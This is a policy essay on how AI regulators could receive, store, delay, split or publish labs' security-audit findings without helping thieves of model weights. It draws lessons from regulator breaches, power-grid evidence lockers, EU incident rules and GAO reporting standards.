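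A smaller breach in 2015 is the only one of these cases with a count of the flaws a thief could use. An intruder got into the private part of the database where Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, records flaws, probably with a password that a trusted user had reused on another site. Mozilla found that the intruder had opened 185 non-public entries, 53 of which described severe flaws. It had already fixed 43 of those, and it found that attackers had used one of the other ten against Firefox users.

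So most of the list was of little use when the thief read it, and Mozilla could trace only one attack to it. A stolen audit of an AI lab could stay useful for longer. Firefox updates itself on most people's computers, so a fix reaches nearly everyone within days, while an audit also records how the lab is organised and what it fails to monitor. A thief who wants model weights also needs only one entry to work. There is no public record of an attack that used findings stolen in the regulators' breaches above, but such an attack would be hard to trace, because a bank can seldom tell whether an intruder had help from an email to an examiner.

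### Why one store is worth more than its parts

Consider what an AI regulator might keep to plan its work. The labs and details here are invented.

| Lab | Open critical findings | Logs every read of its weights? | Who manages its encryption keys | Next inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, due in 30 days | No | Supplier X | March |
| B | None | Yes | Supplier X | June |
| C | 3, two of them overdue | In part | Its own staff | None planned |
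| D | 1, repair awaiting a test | Yes | Supplier X | April |
| E | None, but last audited two years ago | Unknown | Supplier Y | None planned |

A spy would find the table more useful than any single lab's full report, though an official might think it safe to email because it contains no account names, passwords or steps to reproduce anything. A spy who wanted one advanced model from any lab could use the table to pick Lab C, which is slow to make repairs and doesn't expect intruders. One who wanted several models could pick Supplier X, which isn't even on the regulator's list of labs. A break-in there might give access to three labs. Lab B looks the safest but uses the same supplier, and its own audit report might not show that this matters.

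A full report on Lab A would help an attacker only against Lab A, but a table comparing all five labs would help a spy choose which one to attack. Without the table, the spy would have to steal from each lab to choose as well, and each attempt could set off an alarm. The table also records what the regulator doesn't know, such as whether Lab E keeps logs, and those gaps could show a careful intruder where an attack might go unnoticed.

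Suppose each of the five labs has a 5% chance in any year of losing its own audit file to a spy, and the thefts are independent. The chance of losing all five in the same year is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. If a regulator also holds copies of all five files and has the same 5% chance of a breach, the chance that a spy gets the full set rises to about one in 20. The average number of files stolen each year also roughly doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5, because the labs still keep their own copies.

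These figures are only an illustration, and two of the assumptions skew the comparison in opposite directions. Thefts from labs aren't independent, since the same intelligence service may target all of them and they may share suppliers. The chance of losing all five files without a regulator is therefore well above one in three million. The 5% for the regulator may also be too low, because a store with all five files would attract more effort than any one lab. Government agencies' email also isn't usually built to withstand the most capable attackers in RAND's classes.

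The record above gives little reason to assume that a regulator would be much harder to breach than the labs. Intruders got into the OCC through an unwatched service account and into the Korean institute through a flaw in its permissions. CISA, which has more security expertise than most agencies, lost control of its gateway while the product's maker was still working on a patch, though its encryption seems to have held. State agencies with smaller budgets would probably do worse, though Illinois will hold few audit findings that aren't already public. If a regulator's yearly chance of a breach were 1% instead of 5%, it would add only 0.05 stolen files a year on average, a small risk to accept for being able to supervise the industry.

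An intruder might also change entries in a shared store, which could lead the regulator to believe falsely that Lab C had finished its repairs. Investigators at the OCC and CISA focused mainly on who had read what. The compromised OCC account had administrator-level privileges, which raises the question of whether the agency also checked for alterations.

### What companies do after a breach

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon paused electronic sharing with the OCC in April 2025, according to people who spoke to Robertson and colleagues. Sagalow (2025), of S&P Global Market Intelligence, cites media reports that Bank of America did the same. Banks can't normally refuse information to their supervisor. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, called the move "historic" and saw it as a fundamental breakdown of the agency's authority to examine banks.

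That seems overstated, since the banks had changed how they sent information but not, as far as anyone has reported, what they were willing to disclose. The OCC pointed out that its examiners who work inside the banks could still get the information they needed. Carleton Goss, another former OCC lawyer, told Sagalow that the banks' position wasn't crazy, because they owe confidentiality to other people as well. Email had been convenient for both sides, but advisers suggested alternatives including paper, flash drives and encrypted platforms.

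Citigroup kept sharing information with the OCC as before. It was under an OCC order to fix earlier problems and had more to lose by annoying the regulator. Whether a company pulls back after a breach may therefore depend more on its standing with the regulator than on its view of the risk. If AI labs behaved the same way, a regulator would keep receiving full information from labs already in trouble and get less from those that felt secure enough to refuse.

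The OCC's handling of the news did as much harm to trust as the hack itself. Some banks learned how serious the hack was from Bloomberg, two months after the agency had shut the intruder out. Even then, the OCC couldn't tell them which of their data had been taken. It offered to give each bank the email domains that appeared in the stolen messages, so that banks could search their own records for what they had sent. American Banker's *OCC unsure if hacked bank data was sold on dark web* reported that the agency also didn't know where the data had gone. A regulator that kept a register of the sensitive documents it held, and of who had received them, could have told banks within days what had been taken.

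In South Korea the institute notified the affected firms quickly, and its director apologised publicly three days after discovering the hack. Its members were still dismayed. One worker at a financial group's technology company said that firms relied on the institute for many security matters and that he expected to worry more from now on (Jeon, 2026, *Financial Security Institute holds security event two days after disclosing hack*). But the firms themselves had asked for the easier logins. Companies want a regulator to protect their files and to be convenient to deal with, and after a breach they tend to forget that they wanted convenience.

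The effect of a breach on AI labs' reporting would depend largely on whether they were required to hand over findings. Banks had to keep dealing with the OCC after its breach, though the agency lost some speed and goodwill. A lab that volunteers its full report to CISA can stop, and one that has never volunteered anything now has a good argument for not starting. In Illinois, where labs choose their own redactions, a lab could cite any breach of a state agency as a reason to remove more.

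Compulsory reports can also become less useful without anyone breaking a rule. After a breach, a lab's lawyers might ask the auditor to describe Finding 14 as "opportunities to strengthen access management" and to explain the rest in a meeting where nobody takes notes. The regulator would still receive a report on time. No study has measured whether this happens after breaches, and the closest evidence is the banks' reaction in 2025. But it is plausible, because it has no downside for the company and an outsider would struggle to notice it.

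The sooner a lab learned of a breach, the more damage it could prevent. If it heard within a day that someone had stolen its file, it could close the evaluation account, change the passwords and start watching the other accounts on the list. After a delay as long as the OCC's two months or CISA's five, those steps might come too late. US breach-notification laws mostly cover personal data, such as names and account numbers, so they might not require a state to tell a lab that someone had stolen a confidential file about how it stores its model weights.

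## How can a regulator act on findings without storing them?

An intruder in a regulator's network can take only what is stored there, and a regulator can often act on a finding without keeping a copy. To make the invented lab fix its evaluation account, an official needs to know that Finding 14 exists, that it is critical and that the fix is due in 30 days. The official may want to confirm that the auditor is right by reading Appendix C, which gives the steps to reproduce the problem, but reading it once is usually enough.

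There are several ways to arrange this. In each, the sensitive information still exists, but either someone else holds it or the regulator holds it for a shorter time.

| Design | How it works | Who has to be trustworthy | What an attacker could still take | What the regulator can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading at the lab | Inspectors read the full report on the lab's premises and take no copy | The lab, which has to let them in and show them everything | The inspectors' notes; the lab's own copy | Check a detail later without another visit |
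| Evidence locker | The lab puts evidence in an encrypted store, where auditors view it for a limited time | Whoever runs the locker | Evidence for audits in progress | Return to the evidence after the audit |
| Auditor's opinion | An auditor sees everything and gives the regulator a conclusion | The auditor | The opinion; the auditor's papers on several labs | Check the auditor's judgement |
| Split report | The regulator's copy has code numbers, and someone else holds the key to them | The holder of the key | The coded half, which may be enough to guess the rest | Act on technical detail without asking for the key |
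| Deletion after use | The regulator reads the full report, decides what to do and deletes it | The regulator's staff and computer systems | Anything the regulator has not yet deleted | Compare this year's findings with last year's |
| Delivery after the fix | The lab sends each finding once it has closed it | The lab | Closed flaws and lasting facts about the lab | Press for repairs, or warn other labs early |

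### Reading at the lab

Illinois will let labs require auditors to work on site and take no copies, and a state could put its own inspectors under the same terms. In the invented case, an inspector would read Finding 14 in a room at the lab, watch an engineer try the steps in Appendix C, and leave with a note that the finding is genuine, critical and due for repair in 30 days. Someone who stole the note would learn that the lab had a serious problem, but not which account to use in an attack.

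The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has a similar arrangement. Under the standard agreement it has used since the early 1970s, a state can ask the agency to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises. The agency doesn't need a copy as long as the documents stay available for it to examine again.

An inspector who keeps no copy of the report depends on the lab to produce the same document at the next visit, and the lab could soften Finding 14 in the meantime. To guard against this, the auditor could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of the report on the day it signs, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from the file. Changing one word of the report produces a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. At each visit the inspector would recalculate the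 fingerprint and compare it with the one the auditor sent. A match proves only that the report hasn't changed, so it wouldn't reveal anything the auditor missed.

The lab also has to give the regulator access, and the North American power industry shows what can happen when companies don't. In March 2014, FERC, the US energy regulator, ordered rules on protecting substations, which became a standard called CIP-014. Companies must identify the substations whose loss could cause widespread instability, assess how someone might attack them and write a plan to protect them. Together these documents would come close to the list of nine substations that the *Wall Street Journal* left out of its story. The standard therefore required companies to keep all the evidence at their own facilities, so auditors had to travel to read it.

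During the pandemic, some companies refused to let the auditors in, and some also refused to show the documents over a secure video link, according to FERC's *Order Approving Modifications to the Compliance Section of Reliability Standard CIP-014* (2022). NERC, the industry body that audits the companies, said it then had no way to check compliance until a company chose to lift its restriction.

An AI law that relied on regulators reading findings at the lab would need a way to deal with labs that refuse access. It could make refusal a violation with its own fine, or let the regulator demand a copy after a set number of days. Brundage and colleagues suggest a remedy from financial auditing, in which an auditor who is refused access without justification assumes the worst about what the company is withholding.

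Some audit material can leave the lab. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts the information auditors use by how much its exposure would help an attacker. Organisation charts and written policies carry little risk, and much of it is already public or nearly so. Descriptions of procedures carry a moderate risk because they can reveal how a control works. Logs, infrastructure details and model weights carry the most risk. An inspector could read the storage records on site and take away the lab's encryption policy, which is enough to show later what the lab had promised.

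### The power industry's evidence lockers

In February 2022 NERC asked FERC to drop the requirement to keep CIP-014 evidence on site. NERC had built an online Secure Evidence Locker, which it already used for its other security audits. A company uploads its evidence through an encrypted connection. The locker encrypts the files again on arrival and keeps each company's files separate. NERC said that it never extracts or backs up the files and that it removes them when the audit ends.

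The Edison Electric Institute, which represents large power companies, objected that the locker would make it easier for a hostile state to obtain the whole industry's information at once, and that companies couldn't verify that NERC had deleted their files. FERC approved the change anyway in June 2022, reasoning that the locker was secure and already in routine use, and that limiting auditors to site visits could increase risk if it made their checks late or shallow.

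FERC's answer on hostile states is reasonable, since the locker holds only the evidence for audits in progress. Its answer on deletion is weaker, because FERC repeated NERC's description of the policy without giving companies a way to check that NERC follows it.

A company that doesn't trust NERC's locker may build its own for the auditors to log in to. This option would suit an AI lab best, because the lab would hold the encryption keys and could see who had opened which file. The institute warned that some companies might not be able to use it, because they require outsiders to have training and background checks, and the auditors might not agree to them. FERC replied that the institute had offered no specific examples.

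In 2023 one of the regional bodies that carry out the audits offered companies three ways to share their CIP-014 files, according to NPCC's *CIP ERT Overview and Lessons Learned* (2023). Auditors could view the files directly on the company's system or log in to a remote desktop there, or the company could upload the files to the locker. The locker still appears to be in routine use, since NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026) has a chapter on its reference numbers.

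If the lab runs the locker, it can see which files the auditors open and in what order, and might guess what they are looking for. This matters more when the regulator suspects dishonesty. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should test AI models in environments where the company can't observe or influence the tests. They describe trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used sealed-off areas of computer chips to protect both sides' material, but only on small systems that weren't in live use. For now, an auditor who wants to hide a line of inquiry has to open many irrelevant files as well.

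Lockers also protect only the evidence. If NERC finds a violation, the details may still reach FERC in a confidential notice. In the invented case, a locker would keep the screenshots and the password's location out of the regulator's files, but the case file would still describe an unlogged account that can read unencrypted weights.

### An auditor who gives only an opinion

Investors rely on an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts without seeing the invoices. A regulator could likewise let an auditor see everything at an AI lab and ask only whether the lab meets the standard. The value of the answer depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this. The table summarises the levels with the researchers' rough cost estimates, which they call very uncertain. The last column is an inference about the invented lab.

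| Level | What the auditor does | Rough cost | Would it uncover Finding 14? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Spends a few weeks on one AI system, relying heavily on what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 | Probably not |
| 2, moderate | Spends months gathering direct evidence from samples of records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | If the sample included the weight store |
| 3, high | Works with the lab for years, with access to everything and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very probably |
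| 4, very high | Checks continuously for deliberate deception, with unannounced inspections by several teams | Several million dollars a year | Almost certainly, even if the lab hid it |

A lab could therefore receive an honest, favourable opinion at Level 1 even if anyone in its research group could copy the weights. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable AI, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs. In January 2026 they expected the methods for Level 2 to be ready by the middle of that year, and those for Level 3 possibly by early 2027 if large investments began soon. A regulator that can get only a Level 1 or Level 2 opinion should be slow to give up its right to inspect for itself.

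Better audit opinions also require storing some of the findings again. At Level 3, an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues want this body to be a non-profit like the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, so it need not be the agency that enforces AI law. But a thief could still get the full reports on several labs from one organisation.

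The auditor holds sensitive material at every level. Gomez and colleagues point out that hiring an outside firm for all of a lab's internal auditing requires the broadest sharing of sensitive information, which may not be feasible for labs whose models could do great harm. They think the most flexible arrangement is a chief auditor on the lab's staff who brings in outside specialists and can keep the most sensitive data from them. This exposes less information, but a regulator has less reason to believe the chief auditor's conclusions because the auditor works for the lab.

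An opinion also leaves out details that an enforcement officer needs. An officer who reads "The lab does not meet the standard for access control" won't learn that the lab can't tell whether somebody has already copied its weights. The law could require the auditor to report such details directly to the regulator. British bank auditors are already legally required to tell regulators about certain serious matters they come across in their work. A similar duty for AI auditors might cover any critical finding still unresolved after its deadline and any published security claim that the auditor found to be untrue.

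### Splitting and deleting

Some power companies avoid naming their most important substations even in internal discussions, according to the Edison Electric Institute, and use invented names instead. A regulator's copy of an audit report could do the same. The entry might read:

> Finding 14 is critical and concerns system K-27. An internal account can read unencrypted weights without leaving a record. The fix is due in 30 days.

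The auditor should hold the key that links K-27 to the evaluation account, separately from the entry, so that a thief would need both to identify the account. If the lab had the only key, it could later claim that K-27 was a harmless test account. But the code hides only the account's name, which the regulator needed least, and a thief could still learn from the rest of the entry what kind of account to look for.

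Numbering can also mean giving each reader a slightly different copy, so that a leaked page identifies who received it. This should make officials more careful, but it doesn't stop an intruder from reading an official's mailbox. If the intruder then leaks the copy, the official might be blamed.

Deleting files would have reduced what was at risk at CISA, which held 16 years of chemical plants' files. Deletion protects less against an intruder who stays, as the OCC's apparently did for about 21 months. Even if each report had been deleted after three months, that intruder could have read most of them first.

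US federal agencies also can't destroy records except under schedules the National Archives has approved, so an AI law or the regulator would have to arrange a short retention schedule in advance. A regulator that has deleted a finding may struggle to defend a fine based on it two years later. It could keep the auditor's fingerprint of the report and require the lab to keep the report itself, as Illinois does. If the lab then challenged the fine, it would have to produce a report that matched the fingerprint or explain why it couldn't.

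### Who would hold the findings under RAND's four models?

The number of these designs a regulator can use depends on what kind of regulator it is. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, describes four ways of organising security rules for AI labs, including who would inspect and certify the labs. The table also shows who would end up with the findings, which is an inference from those roles.

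| Model | Who checks the labs | Who would probably hold findings |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards enforced by the government | A new institute in the Commerce Department, through audits, inspections and its own penetration tests | The institute, for every high-risk lab, along with security plans and quarterly risk reports |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | An outside assessor, under a programme in the agency that handles federal purchasing | The assessor and the programme, for labs that want federal customers |
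| Certification by the industry | An outside auditor, with review by a committee of an industry consortium | The auditor and the consortium |
| Self-regulation with government help | The labs themselves, with optional government penetration tests | Each lab, and the government testers for labs that use them |

RAND rates the government-enforced model highest for security, partly because it is the only one that would set standards high enough to stop hostile states. It would also create the largest government collection of information about labs' weaknesses. RAND's summary compares the models on security, likelihood of compliance and burden on industry, but not separately on the risk of a breach at the body that runs the system. Such a breach could cancel some of the security benefit.

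Findings from the institute's own penetration tests would be the hardest to keep out of its files, because its staff would write them. The testers could still leave their working notes at the lab, and the government could classify the results.

The federal purchasing model would extend FedRAMP, the programme that checks cloud services before agencies use them. FedRAMP has traditionally required providers to submit an updated list of their open weaknesses every month. If it required the same of AI labs, officials would be storing a nearly current list of the labs' weaknesses, which would defeat the aim of acting on findings without storing them.

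The industry model keeps the findings away from the government but could expose them to competitors. A committee that reviews a lab's audit might include people from rival labs, who would be interested in how the lab stores its research as well as whether the storage is safe. "Clean teams", which companies use during merger negotiations, would reduce this risk. Their members see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where the knowledge would give an unfair advantage. This restriction would be hard to maintain for long in a small industry where people often change employers.

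### Europe's 24-hour rule

A regulator can also limit what it holds by choosing when to receive information. The EU has chosen to receive it very early for flaws in commercial products. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are already using in a product with digital elements sold in the EU, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

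The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited flaw and a fuller account within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go through one website to ENISA and to a national response team, which normally passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the national team may also share some of the information with the authorities that enforce product rules.

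The law wouldn't apply to Finding 14 because the evaluation account isn't part of a product and nobody has evidence that an attacker has used it. It could apply to a flaw in an app that the lab sells in Europe once attackers were exploiting that flaw.

In October 2023, when the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts objected to the 24-hour deadline in an open letter. They warned that many government agencies would soon have an up-to-date list of software with unfixed flaws, which intruders would want to steal and governments might be tempted to use for spying. They also feared that the rule would discourage researchers from reporting flaws to manufacturers. They asked legislators to ban agencies from using the reports for intelligence or attacks, and to start the 24-hour period only when a fix was available.

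The EU kept the 24-hour deadline but lets a national team delay circulating a report in exceptional circumstances, particularly when the manufacturer asks. The delay must be justified on cybersecurity grounds and last only as long as strictly necessary, and the team must tell ENISA about it and explain why. In a few extreme cases, ENISA at first gets only an outline with the product and the general nature of the attack. The European Commission adopted more detailed conditions for withholding reports on 11 December 2025, and neither the Council nor the European Parliament objected.

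The delay clause partly answers the experts' objection, because an especially dangerous flaw need not reach every national team. But at least one government still learns of the flaw within a day or so, possibly before a fix exists, and the clause doesn't address the fear that this government might exploit it.

The case for the 24-hour rule is stronger in one respect than the experts allowed. As with a breach report, an attacker already knows the flaw, and other users may be under attack and need a warning. The rule is therefore a reasonable model for AI labs reporting stolen weights, but a poor one for audit findings.

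The reporting website opened on time on 11 September. ENISA had published its address only the day before, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, so companies couldn't practise on the live system. Six days before the launch, ComplexDiscovery reported that a person would have to type in every report because companies' own software couldn't submit it. ENISA advised companies to wait if the site was down. It also disclosed that its 72-hour counter could show a report as overdue too early.

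These faults in the service don't show whether the website is secure. ENISA says it is responsible for protecting what companies submit and must take "appropriate technical and organizational measures." Public accounts so far cover the launch but not the number of reports or how often national teams have delayed them, so it is too early to judge whether the clause works. Manufacturers also seem to face little immediate pressure to report, because the law's fines appear to start only in December 2027, when most of its other requirements take effect.

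### What would a 90-day delay achieve?

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much an AI regulator could gain by waiting for repairs, as the experts wanted the EU to do. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a lab's auditors record 40 findings a year, spread evenly, and that the lab fixes half of its open findings every 60 days. A finding then stays open for 60 ÷ ln 2 days on average, which is about 87. The number open at any time is the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days they stay open:

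> (40 ÷ 365) × 87 ≈ 9.5

If the lab reports every finding immediately, the regulator has about 9.5 open findings on file at any time. If the lab waits 90 days, 2^(−90/60), or 35%, of findings are still open when it reports them, so the regulator has about 3.4 open findings on file.

| Delay before reporting | Open findings on the regulator's files | Open findings the regulator doesn't know about |
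|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 0 |
| 30 days | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| 90 days | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| 180 days | 1.2 | 8.3 |

The last column shows the downside of the delay. With a 90-day wait, the deadline for Finding 14 would pass 60 days before the regulator learned of the problem, and the lab would be under no official pressure to meet it. If labs sent findings only after fixing them, the middle column would fall to zero, but a lab could avoid reporting a finding by leaving it unfixed.

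The figures are also based on a steady flow of findings. If the auditor delivered all 40 on one day each year, immediate reporting would put 40 open findings in the regulator's files that day. A 90-day delay would cut this to about 14. The yearly average would be the same, but a thief who knew when the report was due could break in when the files held the most open findings.

The delay helps much less with weaknesses that take years to fix. Suppose that 5 of the 40 findings a year concern how the lab is organised, such as research and storage teams sharing one network, and that the lab fixes half of these every two years. The file then holds an average of about 22.7 open findings with immediate reporting and 16.2 with a 90-day delay, a reduction of 29%, compared with 65% before. The five slow findings a year account for most of the 16.2, and they are also the most useful to a patient intelligence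 service.

Delaying reports also barely reduces the number of findings on file. If the regulator deleted nothing for five years, it would hold 200 findings with immediate reporting and about 190 with the delay. Nearly all of them would be closed, but closed findings can still show where a lab tends to make mistakes.

Under a better compromise, the auditor would immediately send the regulator only the finding's number, its severity and the deadline for fixing it. The lab would supply the description after the fix. If the lab missed the deadline, an inspector would read the finding at the lab. The regulator would always know how many critical findings were open, which it wouldn't know under a 90-day delay. Anyone who stole the list could learn this number too, so the list would still need protection.

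### If the regulator has to keep the full report

Sometimes the regulator will need the document itself, for example to prove a disputed violation in court. The regulator's system should be at least as secure as the law requires the lab's to be, since a thief can use either copy. A general duty to take appropriate measures, like ENISA's, leaves too much to the agency's judgement.

The amount of material is small enough to make strict protection practical. If five labs each had 40 findings a year, a few people could handle all 200 in one locked room on computers with no network connection. Nobody should email the reports, since the OCC's intruder found so much in email. Each lab's files should be encrypted separately, with the keys stored out of an intruder's reach, as CISA's were. Any table that compares the labs should stay in the same room, under the strictest access rules.

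The regulator should also log who opens each file, and someone outside its computer department should read that log. The auditors' cryptographic fingerprints would show whether an intruder had altered a report. The regulator needs a register of the sensitive documents it holds, and the law should require it to tell a lab about a theft within one day.

An outside auditor should test all of this every year and retest the repairs. The auditor's report would list the security flaws in a store that held every lab's weaknesses, so the officials who oversee the regulator should read it on the regulator's premises and take no copy.

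## What can the public be told without helping an attacker?

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve (2023), which had supervised the bank, published both facts seven weeks later. Until then, secrecy had kept the findings from thieves and competitors, but also from the depositors whose money was at risk. An AI regulator that kept labs' findings perfectly secure could leave the public just as uninformed.

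### What secrecy hid at Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve listed the 31 findings by title and date. At least 12 were about computer systems and security, including "Vulnerability remediation" and "Privileged access management" (controlling the most powerful accounts). Supervisors had told the bank about the first of these in June 2020, so it had been open for two years and nine months. Fifteen of the findings were more than a year old.

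According to the Fed's review, supervisors didn't fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and didn't do enough to make it fix the problems they found. In 2021 they told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding, a confidential agreement to fix problems with its information technology. They later dropped the idea because they felt that policymakers at the time wouldn't pursue it. Outsiders couldn't object because they didn't know. Officials at the Fed's board were meanwhile rating the San Francisco Reserve Bank's supervision "Strong" or "Effective" every year, and those ratings were also internal, so the secrecy protected the supervisors as well as the bank.

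The Fed also released more than two dozen of the underlying letters and reports. Its *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* explains that the public interest outweighed the need for confidentiality. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) cautions that staff wrote the review quickly and with the benefit of hindsight. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the Fed's inspector general later criticised the supervisory staff more, and the loosening of bank rules less, than the review had. Outsiders could compare the two accounts, but only after the bank had failed.

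### Would publication have caused a run?

Banks lend out most of the money that their depositors can withdraw at any time. If a supervisor announced that a bank had three times as many warnings as its peers, each depositor would have a reason to leave before the others did. The withdrawals could destroy a bank that might otherwise have fixed its problems. SVB collapsed after it announced a loss on bond sales and customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, has proposed making financial stability one of eight factors that officials weigh before they disclose confidential information, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026).

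The risk of a run is a strong argument for keeping findings about banks secret, but a weak one for AI labs. Most of a lab's customers pay for a service as they use it, so a customer who cancels last loses little. Bad publicity could still cost a lab revenue, but that pressure seems to make software vendors patch faster. The danger from publishing a lab's findings comes from attackers, and officials can avoid much of it by leaving out technical detail or waiting. Leaving out detail protects a bank less, because a single number can start a run.

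The OCC (2026) gives another reason for secrecy, which is that banks and supervisors need confidentiality to exchange information candidly. For labs, this concern, like the fear of fines, mainly affects what engineers volunteer in interviews.

A published count of findings might also have misled SVB's depositors about the bank's problems. Only seven of the 31 findings were about liquidity or interest rates, two of the main causes of the failure. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared this style of examination to management consulting and urged examiners to focus on a bank's core risks. A depositor who saw only the total couldn't have known whether the bank was short of cash or slow to patch its servers. The number of findings more than a year old, 15, would have been more informative because old findings show whether the bank did what its supervisors told it to do.

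Republican Senator Bill Hagerty accepts that confidentiality is useful but thinks regulators have abused it. In a letter to four banking officials, Hagerty (2026) recounts that the FDIC sent banks confidential letters telling them to pause or refrain from providing cryptocurrency services. Because of that confidentiality, the banks effectively couldn't publish the letters or easily challenge them in court. He also complains that in 2022 a regional Fed president cited confidentiality when she refused to give a senator information about an institution's account at the Fed. Hagerty has a political interest in these examples, but his point applies whatever one thinks of cryptocurrency. An AI regulator could use secrecy to pressure a lab just as easily as to go easy on one.

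In the summer of 2026, the FDIC and the OCC both proposed letting banks show confidential findings to more outsiders, such as service providers and potential merger partners, without asking permission first. The recipients would have to sign agreements that the regulator could enforce. The OCC would also let banks share findings with non-profit bodies, which might allow academic research. The general public would gain much less, mainly the chance to see records that are at least 25 years old. Under the OCC's proposal, information that a bank created for its own purposes would not become the supervisor's confidential information merely because the bank had shared it. A similar rule for AI would leave a lab free to publish an audit it had commissioned.

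### Telling readers that something is missing

U.S. government auditors have dealt with this problem for decades because they must report publicly on the security of government computers. They follow standards written by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Under GAO's *Reporting Confidential or Sensitive Information*, auditors who leave out sensitive material "should disclose in the report that certain information has been omitted" and explain why the omission is necessary. Paragraph 9.10 of the standards, in *Report Content*, adds that the report should describe the nature of the missing information.

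The auditors must also consider whether the omission could distort the results or conceal improper or illegal practices. If it could, they must reword the report so that readers don't draw the wrong conclusions. An auditor who followed this rule couldn't have approved the invented public summary of Finding 14, which left out the possible theft.

The duty to disclose omissions has some gaps. The notice can be general, and auditors can leave it out if the missing information isn't necessary to meet the audit's objectives. If those objectives are narrow, auditors could therefore omit a good deal without saying so. Where a records request might reach a restricted report, auditors may also write down only general information and give officials the details orally. This keeps the details out of any document that could be stolen or requested, but it also leaves no written record to check if officials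 later deny being told.

These standards don't automatically bind a private firm that audits an AI lab. Illinois requires a different set, "generally accepted auditing standards". But legislators could write the same duty into law in a sentence or two. It would go further than METR's redaction statements because it requires a reason for the omission as well as an opinion on whether the omission matters.

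### Two versions of one report

GAO often writes a restricted report first and a public one later. In September 2025 it sent the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) a report marked "limited official use only" on a computer system that supports research using the genetic and health data of about a million veterans. The public version, *Privacy and Cybersecurity* (2026), came out eight months later, after VA checked the draft for information that might endanger its systems.

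A citizen can learn quite a lot from it. VA had encrypted the data, but it had not reviewed every user account each quarter as its own procedure required. It had set secure configurations for only one of the servers that support research, and it fell short of federal logging requirements in a key component. By March 2026, VA had carried out nine of GAO's 13 recommendations, three partly and one not at all. GAO confirmed this by examining documents, so the public did not have to rely on VA's word alone.

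The public can't learn the system's name, the detailed findings or what the recommendations asked for. Withholding the name may not hide much, since the report describes what the system does and how many research studies use it. An attacker would also know that four repairs were unfinished two months before publication. GAO and VA evidently thought it acceptable to disclose this much without the technical detail, and the eight months had given VA time to deal with most of the problems.

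GAO can also vouch for an assessment that the public never sees in full. Congress required VA to commission an outside assessment of its cybersecurity, and GAO (2025) reported that the assessor, MITRE, had appropriately chosen five key systems to examine and that VA's plan for repairs generally met the law's requirements. A legislature could order the same check on AI audits, so that readers of a public summary would know that someone independent of the lab and the auditor had reviewed the work.

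Other auditors now withhold passages instead of whole reports. The Social Security Administration's inspector general used to limit the distribution of any report that contained sensitive material. According to *Mandatory Reviews*, the office now redacts that material so that it can publish every report.

### Nuclear plants and New York schools

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes much less about each site. Its inspectors stage mock attacks on nuclear plants, and since 2005 the law has required the commission to report the results to Congress every year in classified and unclassified versions. The unclassified version mostly gives totals for the industry. For a single plant, the commission typically publishes a cover letter and withholds the inspection report.

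The commission normally grades a plant's safety problems green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of seriousness. In public letters about security, it usually discloses only whether a finding is green or "greater than green". People who live near the plant can therefore learn that inspectors found something serious, but not whether it was white, yellow or red, or whether it concerned a fence or a guard. The commission's practice is to make the plant put temporary protection in place before the inspectors leave, which makes this limited disclosure safer. An AI regulator could do the same by requiring the lab in the invented case to disable the evaluation account on the day of the audit, even if the permanent repair took another month.

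New York's state comptroller, who audits school districts, publishes some findings from an audit and gives others to officials in confidence. The comptroller's *East Hampton Union Free School District* (2023) reported that the district had not secured user accounts on its network and had no plan for a computer failure. It also states, on the same page, that the auditors "confidentially communicated sensitive IT weaknesses to officials".

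It isn't obvious how the auditors decide which findings to publish and which to keep confidential. *NY State Comptroller DiNapoli Releases School District Audits* (2022) reproduces the public finding that 92 of the Arkport district's 748 network accounts were unneeded and nine accounts had unnecessary administrator rights. At Millbrook, 13 employees who had left between 2013 and 2020 still had working accounts at the time of the audit, according to *New York State Comptroller DiNapoli Releases More School District Audits* (2021). Unless Millbrook had closed those accounts before publication, an attacker could have used an old staff list to work out which ones to try. Another audit in the same batch indicated that the confidential weaknesses included "issues related to software updates", from which an attacker could infer that old flaws were worth trying first.

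*NY State Comptroller DiNapoli Releases School District Audits* (2021) reports the comptroller's conclusion that the Spencer-Van Etten district had generally taken adequate steps to protect its data, but it also mentions confidential weaknesses there. A parent can't tell from this whether the weaknesses were trivial. But if the same sentence about confidential weaknesses appears in the audits of good and bad districts, an attacker can't use it to choose between them. That is a reason to use standard wording for labs.

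Official opinions of an organization's security can also conflict. Government Technology reports that the Starpoint district, in a dispute with the comptroller over its cybersecurity, cited a letter from the state's education department praising its policies and access controls. When some of the evidence is confidential, the public has little way to tell which office is right.

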